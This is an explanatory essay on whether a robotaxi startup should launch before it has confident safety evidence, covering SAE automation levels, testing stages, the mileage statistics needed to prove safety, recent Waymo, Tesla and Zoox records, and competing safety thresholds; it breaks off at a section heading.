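# Whether a self-driving startup should deploy its cars before it has confident evidence that they are safe

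## What a company decides when it puts driverless cars on public roads

A driverless car does all the driving with sensors, computers and software, and nobody inside can take over. Companies in the United States and China already run such cars as taxis, or "robotaxis". Before its first launch, each company had to judge whether its car was safe enough. A new company must make that judgment without knowing how often its cars will hurt someone, because serious crashes are rare and its cars have driven few miles. People who favor launching anyway argue that waiting leaves the driving to humans, who cause many crashes, and that companies can get the missing evidence only by driving in real traffic. Opponents reply that a company has no right to test its product on strangers.

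### Levels, operating conditions and human help

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the standard vocabulary, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, a driver-assistance system steers, controls the speed or does both, while a human driver watches the road and handles everything else. From Level 3 upward, an automated system does all the driving while engaged. A Level 3 system may still require a person to take over, a Level 4 system handles its own failures within stated conditions, and a Level 5 system would do so wherever a human could drive. The dispute over early launches is about robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, which are Level 4 in practice.

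SAE assigns a level based on the role that the designers intend for the system, not on its safety, so a Level 4 car that crashed every week would still be a Level 4 car. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the same scheme, explains that levels describe features rather than whole vehicles. A car with lane-centering for the freeway and a valet function that parks it unattended therefore has features at two different levels.

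A system's operating conditions, or operational design domain, are the places, speeds, weather and hours for which its makers designed it. SAE's examples include a vehicle that runs only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Any claim that a driverless car is safe therefore applies only to those conditions, and a company can often make the claim easier to defend by narrowing them. When a Level 4 system fails or is outside its operating conditions, it has to bring the car to a stable stop without help, which may mean pulling onto the shoulder or stopping in the lane.

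A safety driver is an employee who sits in the car, watches the system and takes over when it errs. This provides real but imperfect protection, because watching a machine that is nearly always right is dull. In March 2018, a test car with a safety driver aboard struck a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the oversight of the safety driver as well as the limits of the software, and lists the case in its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*.

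In remote assistance, a person somewhere else advises the car's automated system. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane that looks too big to drive over. An assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In another, the assistant draws a new path around unexpected roadworks. The automated system does the driving throughout, whereas in remote driving a distant human steers and brakes in real time. The difference matters for safety because assistance starts when the system meets something it cannot manage, so software that fails to detect a cyclist has no reason to request help.

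### From the test track to the paying passenger

Companies usually test their cars on closed tracks and in simulation before putting them on public roads. Closed tracks let engineers stage a sudden cut-in or a pedestrian stepping off the curb without endangering anybody, and simulation lets them run the same situation thousands of times with small changes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose that outside examiners use versions of both methods. Their first test resembles a driving-license exam, with set maneuvers at several degrees of difficulty. Their second puts the system into simulated everyday traffic where dangerous encounters happen more often than on real roads, then adjusts the crash count to account for the difference. They propose this because, by their account, no systematic program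 of third-party testing exists yet, and each company designs its own tests for now.

Road testing with a safety driver comes next. Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns, drives its test vehicles in the areas where it plans to launch, and its engineers turn anything unexpected the vehicles meet into new simulated scenarios, one of its directors told The Robot Report. Zoox has tested this way in San Francisco since 2017. *Zoox expands autonomous vehicle testing to Los Angeles* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that the company began in Los Angeles in April 2025 by mapping the streets with a small number of converted cars and safety drivers.

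Companies then remove the safety driver, and they tend to do it quietly, with empty cars or with their own staff as passengers. On February 11, 2023, Zoox made the first run of an employee shuttle in Foster City, California, in a vehicle with no steering wheel, pedals or safety driver. The service was free and open only to employees. *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) reports that Zoox took the same approach in Santa Monica in November 2026, with employees riding before the public does.

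Companies then offer rides to the public, sometimes free at first. Zoox gave the public free rides in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, partly because its vehicle had no manual controls and needed a federal exemption before the company could sell rides in it. Zoox received the exemption at the end of July 2026, and it covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026). Within days, Zoox announced that paid rides would start in Las Vegas the following week, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026).

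When a company then expands its service, it returns to earlier stages of testing. Waymo, the largest American operator, opened in Dallas in February 2026 to people on an interest list, carried nearly 150,000 of them, and opened to everyone on August 4. Its cars there were not yet taking passengers on freeways. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) describes driverless testing on the Dallas freeways as the final step before it offers those routes to the public. Freeways present new operating conditions, and a good record on city streets is only indirect evidence of how the cars will perform on them.

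For people outside the car, the most important of these steps is removing the safety driver. Until then, a human can prevent a crash that the software is about to cause. Afterward, no human can do so reliably, because the passengers have no controls they are supposed to use and the remote assistant is waiting for a call. Deployment usually means offering driverless rides to the public, which comes somewhat later and adds passengers and many more miles. Charging a fare changes the company's accounts and legal position, but the risk per mile to a cyclist in the next lane is the same whether the car is carrying an employee, a paying customer or nobody. The question of whether to launch before there is confident evidence of safety therefore applies from the first driverless mile on a public road, and it becomes more important with each expansion.

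### What is different about a startup

A startup reaches that point with less of almost everything, most clearly miles of driving. When Zoox explained in August 2026 why it thought its robotaxi was safe enough, it cited 3 million miles of real-world driving. Waymo had passed 100 million driverless miles by the time Zoox was signing up its first local business partner in San Francisco, according to The Robot Report. A company younger than Zoox may have a small fraction of either figure. Liu and colleagues estimate that a meaningful evaluation based only on counting crashes would take billions of miles.

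A startup is also short of money. It pays for its cars, engineers and safety drivers out of what investors have given it, and it earns little or nothing until it launches. It usually has only one product, so a long delay or one terrible crash can finish the company. Unlike an established carmaker, which can point to decades of working brakes and decently handled recalls, it has no earlier safety record, so it has to ask regulators and neighbors to trust its methods.

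Most of the companies in this debate are not strictly startups. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. General Motors bought Cruise, another robotaxi developer, in 2016. Zoox was independent until it became an Amazon subsidiary in 2020 (Zoox, 2026). Tesla was selling cars long before it ran taxis. Their cases still bear on the question because a rich parent could not give them a driverless record in advance. Before its first driverless test, each company had to infer from simulation and supervised driving what would happen without a human driver, as a startup must.

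The comparison is weaker on funding, because Waymo could afford years of supervised testing and a company with eighteen months of cash may not have been able to. A fair reply is that a company that cannot pay for the testing should not be in the business.

### How safe, and how sure

"We don't know that the car is safe" can mean that the car's crash rate looks too high, or that nobody has enough evidence to say what the crash rate is. The company must decide how safe the car has to be, measured by the number and severity of crashes per million miles. It must also decide how sure it has to be, measured by how firmly the data rule out a crash rate worse than a stated figure. People in this debate often switch between the two questions, even within a sentence.

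Two imaginary cars show how much the answers to the questions can differ. Suppose human drivers would have 100 crashes over some large number of miles.

The first car has a brilliant design but has hardly left the test track. Its engineers think there is a 90 percent chance that it would have 20 crashes over those miles, and a 10 percent chance that an undiscovered flaw would raise the number to 200. The second car is mediocre but has been tested so thoroughly that there is no serious doubt it would have 95 crashes.

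The first car is expected to have 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 38 crashes, far fewer than the second car's 95. Someone who cares only about expected harm would therefore launch the first car. A regulator who demands 95 percent confidence that a car beats human drivers has to reject it, because the engineers are only 90 percent confident, and has to approve the second car, which is barely safer than the drivers it replaces. Both have the arithmetic right but disagree about how much uncertainty should count against a car.

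All the cars in a fleet normally run the same software, so the 10 percent is the chance that every car has the flaw, not the share of cars that have it. This is a reason to start with a small fleet, which would expose fewer people on the road to the flaw if it exists.

Making a car safer takes better engineering, while learning how safe it is takes more testing, which doesn't change the car. A major software change may improve the driving but also make the miles already driven a poorer guide to how the new version will perform.

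Companies make claims both about how safe their cars are and about how confident they are in that assessment. *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (Axios, 2026) reports Zoox's position that its miles give it "quite a high confidence in our analytical prediction" of the robotaxi's safety. A reader could accept the prediction as a good one and still doubt that 3 million miles are enough to check it, particularly for the rarest and worst crashes. Axios adds that the safety case Zoox published (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe) relies on the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification. Outsiders can now inspect the reasoning, which has some value, but Zoox's confidence doesn't establish how confident they should be.

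### Who runs driverless services in late 2026

Waymo is far ahead in the United States. Its service had reached 14 cities by September 2, 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The next day, MATR reported that Waymo had more than 4,000 vehicles and was providing over 500,000 rides a week (*Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities*, 2026). In late October, the company added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). California's figures for September show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in that state alone. The same figures show that the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

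Tesla's robotaxi service is smaller and growing fast. On September 3, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed one million miles without a safety monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In early November, Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla offers rides with no staff aboard, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). Other counts reach eight by including Tesla's service in California.

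Zoox charges for rides in Las Vegas and plans to do so in San Francisco, Austin and Miami. Baidu's Apollo Go operates in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. None of these four operators is an independent startup.

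## How many miles it takes to be confident that a car is safe

In the United States, about one person dies on the road for every 100 million miles driven. A bad driver can therefore go a whole lifetime without killing anyone, and a startup's car can drive half a million miles without killing anyone even if it is far more dangerous than the drivers around it. The number of miles needed to show whether a car is safe can be calculated fairly exactly.

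### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose that a car has the same small chance r of a death in every mile it drives, independently of the other miles. The probability that it drives one mile without a death is 1 − r, and the probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is very small.

To rule out a rate of r with 95 percent confidence, the company needs a distance so long that a car with that rate would get through it cleanly only 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 minus the confidence and solving for n gives the zero-failure formula:

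miles needed = −ln(1 − confidence) / rate

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At 95 percent confidence the top of the fraction is almost exactly 3, so the required distance is roughly 3 divided by the rate. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. The distance rises to about 420 million miles at 99 percent confidence and falls to about 64 million at 50 percent.

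The figure of 275 million miles appears in the best-known report on the problem, RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). RAND is a policy research institute. *Driving to Safety* mentions that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent confidence for individual components. That would be a weak standard for a whole driving system, because a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass half the time.

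In a test at 95 percent confidence, a car only as safe as human drivers would pass by luck one time in 20. This doesn't mean that a car that passes has a 95 percent chance of being safer than human drivers, because that chance also depends on how safe the car seemed beforehand. This is why companies that run pilots talk about updating their beliefs.

Even a car with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles, and would have only a 22 percent chance of driving that far without one. It could still pass the test after a death, but it would need to drive about 435 million miles in total after one death, or about 580 million after two.

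### Proving that a car is better

Since no large fleet will keep a clean record forever, Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to measure their rates of deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes to within 20 percent, and how far to show that each rate is 20 percent lower than the human one. The table gives the distances for 95 percent confidence. The years are for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, or about 22 million miles a year.

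| Event, with the human rate per 100 million miles | To show a rate no higher than the human one, given a record with no events | To measure the fleet's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | To show a rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (1.09) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
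| Reported injuries (77) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes (190) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

Measuring a rate to within 20 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 96 events. The relative error of a count is inversely proportional to its square root, so the number needed is (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96, where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95 percent confidence. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have 96 deaths.

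Proving an improvement means telling two similar rates apart, and the formula is:

miles needed = car's rate × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (human rate − car's rate))²

Including the 1.645 protects the public by making it unlikely that a bad car passes by luck. The 0.842 is included to protect the company, by giving a car that really is 20 percent better an 80 percent chance of passing. Without the 0.842, the required distance drops to about 5 billion miles, but the better car fails half the time. A company that drove the better car the full 11 billion miles to get this proof would be involved in about 99 deaths, compared with about 124 for human drivers over the same distance.

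The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so small improvements are almost impossible to prove. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take 215 billion miles to prove that a car is 5 percent better than human drivers. Large improvements are much easier to prove. An exact calculation for small counts shows that a car with a fifth of the human death rate would have an 87 percent chance of having no more than two deaths in about 580 million miles, which would be few enough to prove that it is better than human drivers.

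A company can also lower the level of safety it has to show while requiring the same confidence. Kalra and Paddock mention a "non-inferiority" test of whether the car is at most slightly worse than human drivers. If the car is actually 20 percent better and the company only has to rule out that it is more than 20 percent worse, the difference to be detected doubles and the distance required falls from 11 billion miles to less than 3 billion.

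All these calculations assume that the human rate is known exactly. Kalra and Paddock warn that it isn't, and that allowing for this would add to the miles required. They point out that the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Waymo calculates that once the human data cover more than 100 million miles, adding more hardly changes the result, because nearly all the random error comes from the smaller fleet. That seems right about random error, but more data from 1994 wouldn't account for later changes in drivers and cars.

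Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety." Their estimate of hundreds of years assumed a fleet of 100 cars, which is now out of date. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in the second quarter of 2026, bringing its total to 271.3 million. But Waymo says it still doesn't have enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths, so it doesn't report them as a separate category. No startup will be able to detect one before launch if the largest American fleet can't after years of service.

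### Tesla's 380,000 miles

On July 22, 2026, Tesla told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Tesla is not a startup, but a startup might make its first safety claim after about this many miles.

If the claim means that there were no crashes with injuries, the record rules out only rates above about 7.9 injury crashes per million miles at 95 percent confidence (3 divided by 0.38 million miles). The human benchmark in the cities where Waymo operates, based on police records and adjusted for unreported crashes, is 3.77. Twice that rate is still just below 7.9, so the record does not rule it out.

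At 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, an average human driver would have an expected 0.38 × 3.77 = 1.43 injury crashes in 380,000 miles, and the probability of having none would be e^(−1.43), or about 24 percent. If ten startups each ran a fleet exactly as safe as the average human driver, two or three of them could announce that they had driven 380,000 miles with no injury crashes, and the public would hear from those startups rather than the others.

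A clean record should still shift opinion toward the fleet being safer, because a fleet with half the human rate would have one about 49 percent of the time and a fleet with twice the human rate only about 6 percent of the time. But it should hardly change opinion about serious injuries. The human benchmark for crashes with a serious injury or a death is 0.21 per million miles, and a fleet with that rate would have a clean record over the same distance 92 percent of the time.

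To rule out the human rate, a fleet needs to drive about 0.8 million miles without an injury crash, or about 14 million without a serious-injury crash. The 0.8 million is much less than the 3.9 million in the RAND table because it is based on Waymo's benchmark, which counts vehicles in injury crashes on city streets, where crashes are more frequent. RAND divided the injuries reported nationwide by all the miles Americans drove, including those on freeways.

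How long this takes depends on how far each car drives per day. Waymo's 4,000 or so vehicles seem to average roughly 150 miles a day each, a quarter of what RAND assumed for its hypothetical fleet. If nothing went wrong, a startup with 100 cars driving at that rate would need about two months for the injury test, over two and a half years for the serious-injury test, and 50 years for the test for deaths.

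The comparison with human drivers also depends on the city. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, after weighting each city's figure toward the areas where Waymo's cars drive. The average human driver would match Tesla's clean record nearly half the time at the Phoenix rate, but only about 8 percent of the time at the San Francisco rate. In Austin, where Tesla started, Waymo's figure is 3.25, and the average human driver would match the record 29 percent of the time.

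All of this assumes that Tesla's count of zero uses the same criteria as the human benchmark, but Tesla did not define "notable." On the same call, according to Smart Cities Dive, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said that any reports had been "of other [vehicles] impacting us when we were stationary." So there had been some contacts, and Tesla had decided not to count them. They may well have been trivial and the fault of others. But the human benchmark includes every injury crash, whoever caused it, even when a driver is hit from behind at a red light. Leaving such crashes out of Tesla's count alone makes the comparison unfair.

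Tesla has since published more precise figures in its first robotaxi safety report, which covers 4.99 million kilometers (about 3.1 million miles) up to October 18, 2026. The report lists no injuries and no airbag deployments, where human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written news brief. If the count is complete and the benchmark suits the routes, luck is a very unlikely explanation, because a fleet with the human rate of injury crashes would have none over that distance only about once in 8,000 tries. But 3 million miles is still very little evidence about serious injuries. At Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, average human drivers would cover Tesla's distance, or Zoox's 3 million miles, without such a crash about half the time.

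### Why a large total can be worth less than it looks

The formula assumes that every mile is a fair sample of the miles to come. Several ordinary features of the business make that untrue.

Software changes are the hardest problem to get around. A company should fix any fault it finds, but its earlier miles then count for less. Suppose that a startup has driven 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, enough to rule out the human rate of such crashes if they all count, but only 2 million of them with its current software. Those 2 million miles alone rule out only rates above 1.5 per million miles, about seven times the human rate. The earlier miles should count for something, though not in full, and there is no formula for how much. It depends on how much of the system changed and how well the company tested the change.

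Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It argues that researchers do the same when they study automatic braking across several manufacturers, that its newer miles outnumber the older ones, and that splitting the data would reduce statistical power. These are reasonable grounds for a claim about the service as a whole, but weaker grounds for trusting next month's release. Waymo accepts this and assesses the safety of new software separately, with tests before each release.

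A bad update can also go unnoticed for some time. Suppose a fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is Waymo's rate, and an update doubles it. The company would have to drive about 13 million miles on the new version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual level of confidence. Waymo drives that far in three or four weeks. A startup with 100 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need more than two years, and would have replaced the software many times by then.

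Easy routes also make a safety record look better than it would on harder roads. A new service naturally starts where the driving is simple, which is good practice but makes the early miles a poor guide to the later ones. Tesla's service outside Austin was often limited to outlying areas, according to *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, a Reuters story published in The Standard. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, because Waymo has too few miles on them, and covers cities with little or no snow.

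The mix of roads a company's cars drive on can also change. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter hostile to Tesla, reports that the share of miles driven off the highway with Tesla's supervised driver-assistance system rose from 36 to 42 percent in about a year, while crashes with airbag deployments rose steeply both on and off the highway. Motorhead interprets this as a decline in safety. But total miles were also growing, and a shift toward city streets would raise the average crash rate even if the software drove as before. Separate crash rates for each kind of road would show whether the system had become less safe.

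A supervised mile may be recorded as crash-free only because the safety driver took the wheel when the software was about to cause a crash. A startup's record before launch consists almost entirely of supervised miles. The Standard reports that paying customers had traveled 2.5 million miles in Tesla's robotaxis by July 2026, only 380,000 of them without a safety monitor in the car. In early December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, and Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total included supervised driving.

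Companies try to recover the lost information by having engineers review each intervention and work out whether the car would have crashed if the safety driver had not acted, as Kalra and Paddock describe. This is worth doing, but the answer comes from a model of what the car and everyone around it would have done next. The review also misses cases where a nervous safety driver took over before it was clear whether the software could cope. With a safety driver aboard, a crash counts much more against the software than a crash-free mile counts for it.

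Simulation can supply billions of miles, but applying the zero-failure formula to them measures only the crash rate in the simulator. If the programmers never thought of a mattress sliding off a truck at dusk, the car will never meet one, however many simulated miles it drives. Tests weighted toward dangerous encounters, like the one Liu and colleagues propose, require much less computing, but the examiners still need to know how often each danger occurs on real roads, and nobody knows this for the rarest ones. RAND's *When Will We Know Self-Driving Cars Are Safe?* (2016), a commentary by Kalra, stated that no simulation or model could prove a driverless car safe. The tools have improved since then, but this difficulty remains.

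The most persuasive simulations start from real crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every simulated crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is real evidence for a company that has no record on deaths, and a startup could run the same test for its own operating conditions. But because the set includes only crashes that humans got into, the test shows that the car doesn't repeat human mistakes and can't reveal mistakes that only a computer would make.

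The formula also assumes that the chance of a crash in one mile doesn't depend on what happened in the others. But cars in a fleet share software, so a situation that causes one car to make a mistake, such as a flooded underpass or a citywide power cut, may cause dozens to make it on the same afternoon. A fleet can therefore go a long time without a crash and then have several close together, which makes a crash-free period weaker evidence of safety than the formula suggests.

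### What minor crashes and near misses can tell

Serious crashes are too rare to count, so companies count more frequent events instead, which statisticians call surrogate measures. Minor crashes can stand in for serious ones, and near misses, such as emergency braking or passing too close to a cyclist, can stand in for crashes. A startup needs about 96 events to measure any rate to within 20 percent, so if its cars have a near miss every 1,000 miles, it needs 96,000 miles. A hundred cars driving 150 miles a day cover that in a week. The company can then repeat the measurement for every software release, which it couldn't do by counting injuries.

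Waymo's first results from Atlanta show that evidence about injury crashes accumulates faster than evidence about the most serious ones. After 5.4 million miles there, Waymo had 86 percent fewer injury crashes and 94 percent fewer crashes with airbag deployments than the human benchmark, and both differences were statistically significant. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries on average. Having no such crashes would have been weak evidence that Waymo was safer, because average human drivers would also have none about 30 percent of the time.

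Minor crashes can also expose a problem early. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covers the reported crashes of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin over about eight months. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) estimates that the fleet had driven 800,000 miles and gives Tesla's own benchmark for ordinary driving as one minor collision per 229,000 miles. At that rate, the fleet would have had three or four collisions. Fourteen is far too many to attribute to chance, and the service had begun with safety monitors in the cars.

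Tesla's crash rate was fairly well measured, but nobody outside the company could tell how much danger the 14 crashes indicated. Operators of driverless cars have to report almost any contact that does damage, whereas human drivers may not report a minor scrape. In 41 percent of the collisions that Waymo reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Outsiders needed the crash descriptions to tell whether Tesla's 14 were similarly minor, but Fortune (2026) pointed out that federal rules let Tesla withhold them as confidential business information.

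A surrogate such as injury crashes is a good guide to deaths only if the ratio between the two holds steady, and the ratio apparently differs between driverless cars and human drivers. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 18 injury crashes for each one that causes a serious injury or a death. Waymo's cars have about 60, though this figure is rough because it is based on only three serious crashes. The ratios probably differ because Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes. Nearly half of their injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, which are often mild, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious crashes instead of three.

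The next company's cars could depart from the ratio in the other direction, with more deaths than their minor crashes would predict. A car that drives slowly through parking lots and brakes at shadows will have few minor crashes, but may still fail to see a stopped truck at 60 miles per hour. Low-speed miles produce many minor crashes and hardly any deaths, so a surrogate that worked on city streets may be a poor measure of safety on the freeway.

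Some surrogates also miss dangerous events. Tesla prefers airbag deployments to injury counts in the safety data for its supervised system, and calls them a "reliable proxy for collision severity," according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. Airbag deployments are objective and the car records them automatically, but a car can kill a pedestrian without setting off an airbag. Near misses have a similar weakness, because the car usually detects them with the same sensors and software that are being tested. If the software doesn't detect a cyclist, the log won't show a near miss with that cyclist.

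A company can check whether near misses are a good surrogate for serious crashes by testing whether cars or software versions with fewer near misses later have fewer serious crashes. That requires a fleet with enough serious crashes to compare. A startup probably has none, so it has to use the ratio of near misses to serious crashes from human drivers or another company's cars, and it can't tell whether that ratio holds for its own cars.

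## "Safer than the average human driver" and the rival thresholds

The distances in the last section depend on the crash rate that a car has to beat, and most of them used the average rate for human drivers. Regulators, engineers and safety campaigners have proposed several other thresholds. They disagree about which humans to compare the car with, how much better it should be, and whether a crash rate is the right measure. How sure the company has to be that its car meets the threshold is a separate choice, although a stricter threshold usually takes longer to prove.

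### The average driver

A car is safer than the average human driver if it has fewer crashes per mile than human drivers as a whole. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), engineer Philip Koopman and law professor William Widen write that companies typically justify deployment by an expected drop in total road deaths. The best argument for this threshold is that every mile such a car drives in place of an average human lowers the expected number of crashes, so any stricter threshold gives up some of that benefit.

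The problem with this threshold is that the average includes everybody on the road. Goodall (2021) points out in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* that a car with the average crash rate is, statistically, somewhere between a drunk driver and a sober one. To find out how much bad driving raises the average, Goodall used a study that had recorded more than 3,500 American drivers over three years, which showed how often they were drunk, tired or distracted both in ordinary driving and when they crashed. "Model" driving, meaning sober, rested, attentive and cautious, made up about 19 percent of the driving but only 12.3 percent of the crashes, so its crash rate was about two-thirds of the average.

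Across all driving, there were 2,020 crashes per 100 million miles. Leaving out drunk driving lowers the rate only to 2,010, while leaving out distracted driving lowers it to 1,350. The rate for model driving is 1,347.

Alcohol barely changes the average here because it evidently played a part in few of these crashes, which include low-speed bumps that did no damage. It has a much larger effect on the death rate. If drunk drivers drive 1 percent of the miles and cause 30 percent of the deaths, everyone else's death rate is 0.70 / 0.99, or 71 percent of the average. Excluding drunk drivers would then lower the benchmark from 1.09 to 0.77 deaths per 100 million miles and raise the distance a fleet must drive without a death from 275 million miles to about 390 million.

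The human average also mixes roads, weather and vehicles. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest, the Turnpike. Including snowstorms in the average makes a robotaxi that doesn't operate in snow look safer by comparison. Including freeways makes a robotaxi that drives only in the city look less safe, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile.

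Comparisons with human drivers also favor driverless cars because many people drive older cars. Koopman and Widen imagine a driverless fleet with 10 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, entirely because of automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. In their example, a human driving the same new car would be safer than the computer. They call this a "risk subsidy" because the braking makes up for the computer's mistakes. A fair comparison would use similar cars on similar roads in similar weather, which they consider achievable but far from simple.

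### The attentive driver and the "careful and competent" one

An alternative to the average-driver threshold is to compare the car only with sober, attentive drivers. Goodall argues that a car meant only to drive legally should crash no more often than the model driver. Drunk driving is already an offense, so it would be odd to license a car that crashes as often as someone who sometimes drives drunk. A passenger who takes a robotaxi instead of a cab with a sober, attentive driver is also worse off if the robotaxi is only as safe as the average driver.

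A car that is safer than the average driver but less safe than an attentive one would still prevent crashes, and the attentive-driver threshold would keep it off the road. The attentive driver's crash rate is also hard to find, since police record who was distracted in a crash but not how many miles people drive while distracted.

The United Kingdom uses a similar benchmark driver but describes that driver differently. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on a draft of these principles, proposes matching such drivers as the minimum. It defines them as drivers who control the vehicle, anticipate hazards, obey traffic rules, deal safely with other road users, and adapt to road conditions.

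The great advantage of this threshold is that examiners can test a car's behavior before it has any crash record, just as they test a teenager who has never driven alone. The department considered a numerical target but rejected it for now, because small pilots wouldn't produce enough data and police crash records are unreliable in some areas.

But a driving test works on humans partly because the examiner can assume many things, such as that a driver who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will also stop for one in yellow. Software may not stop for the pedestrian in yellow if its training data contained too few people wearing that color, an example that *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) uses to show how machine learning can fail. The department's view that cars which behave carefully in tests will improve road safety overall is plausible, but it is still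 a prediction.

### Positive risk balance and fixed margins

Germany's government-appointed Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) concluded that a government should license an automated system only if doing so "promises" to result in less harm than human drivers cause. The commission called this a positive balance of risks, and engineers now call it "positive risk balance." The commission accepted that some crashes are technically unavoidable and didn't think they should block a system whose overall balance is positive.

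A positive risk balance requires less total harm with the system than without it, so unlike the average-driver threshold, it depends on what the cars replace. By Goodall's figures, car occupants in the United States die about 19 times as often per mile traveled as bus passengers. A robotaxi that halved the death rate for car occupants would still be about nine times as dangerous as the bus for a passenger who switched from it. A fleet that mostly replaced trips by drunk drivers could reduce total harm even if it were less safe than sober drivers.

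The best argument for this threshold is that it directly tests whether people are better off. Few people dispute it as a minimum. When the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on automated vehicles for their joint report of 2022, nobody argued that economic or social benefits would justify more road injuries. The main weakness is that a total does not show who gets hurt. The word "promises" also leaves open how good the evidence has to be.

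Others want a fixed margin over human drivers. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report by Kalra and Groves, compares policies of introducing cars that are 10, 75 or 90 percent better than the average driver. In the British consultation, Bryan Reimer of MIT suggested starting with a margin of 5 to 10 percent and raising it over time, while the Institute of Highway Engineers wanted at least 75 percent fewer casualties on the same kinds of road.

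Requiring a large margin leaves room for mistakes in the benchmark. If the type of road can change the death rate fivefold, a 10 percent improvement could easily be an error in the comparison, but most such errors would be too small to explain a 90 percent improvement. However, any particular margin is somewhat arbitrary, and a larger one takes more miles to prove. The table applies the zero-failure formula, at 95 percent confidence, to the last section's benchmarks of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. It assumes that the model driver's advantage is the same for every kind of crash.

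| What the company has to show | Miles without a death | Miles without an injury crash |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than the average driver | 275 million | 0.8 million |
| 10% better | 305 million | 0.9 million |
| 33% better (Goodall's model driver) | 410 million | 1.2 million |
| 75% better | 1.1 billion | 3.2 million |
| 90% better | 2.7 billion | 7.9 million |

Only a car much better than the threshold is likely to drive these distances with a clean record. If a car had 10 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, its company would need about 51 billion miles to prove that it was better than them. A rule requiring only a 10 percent improvement would therefore allow cars whose advantage nobody could confirm.

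### Absence of unreasonable risk

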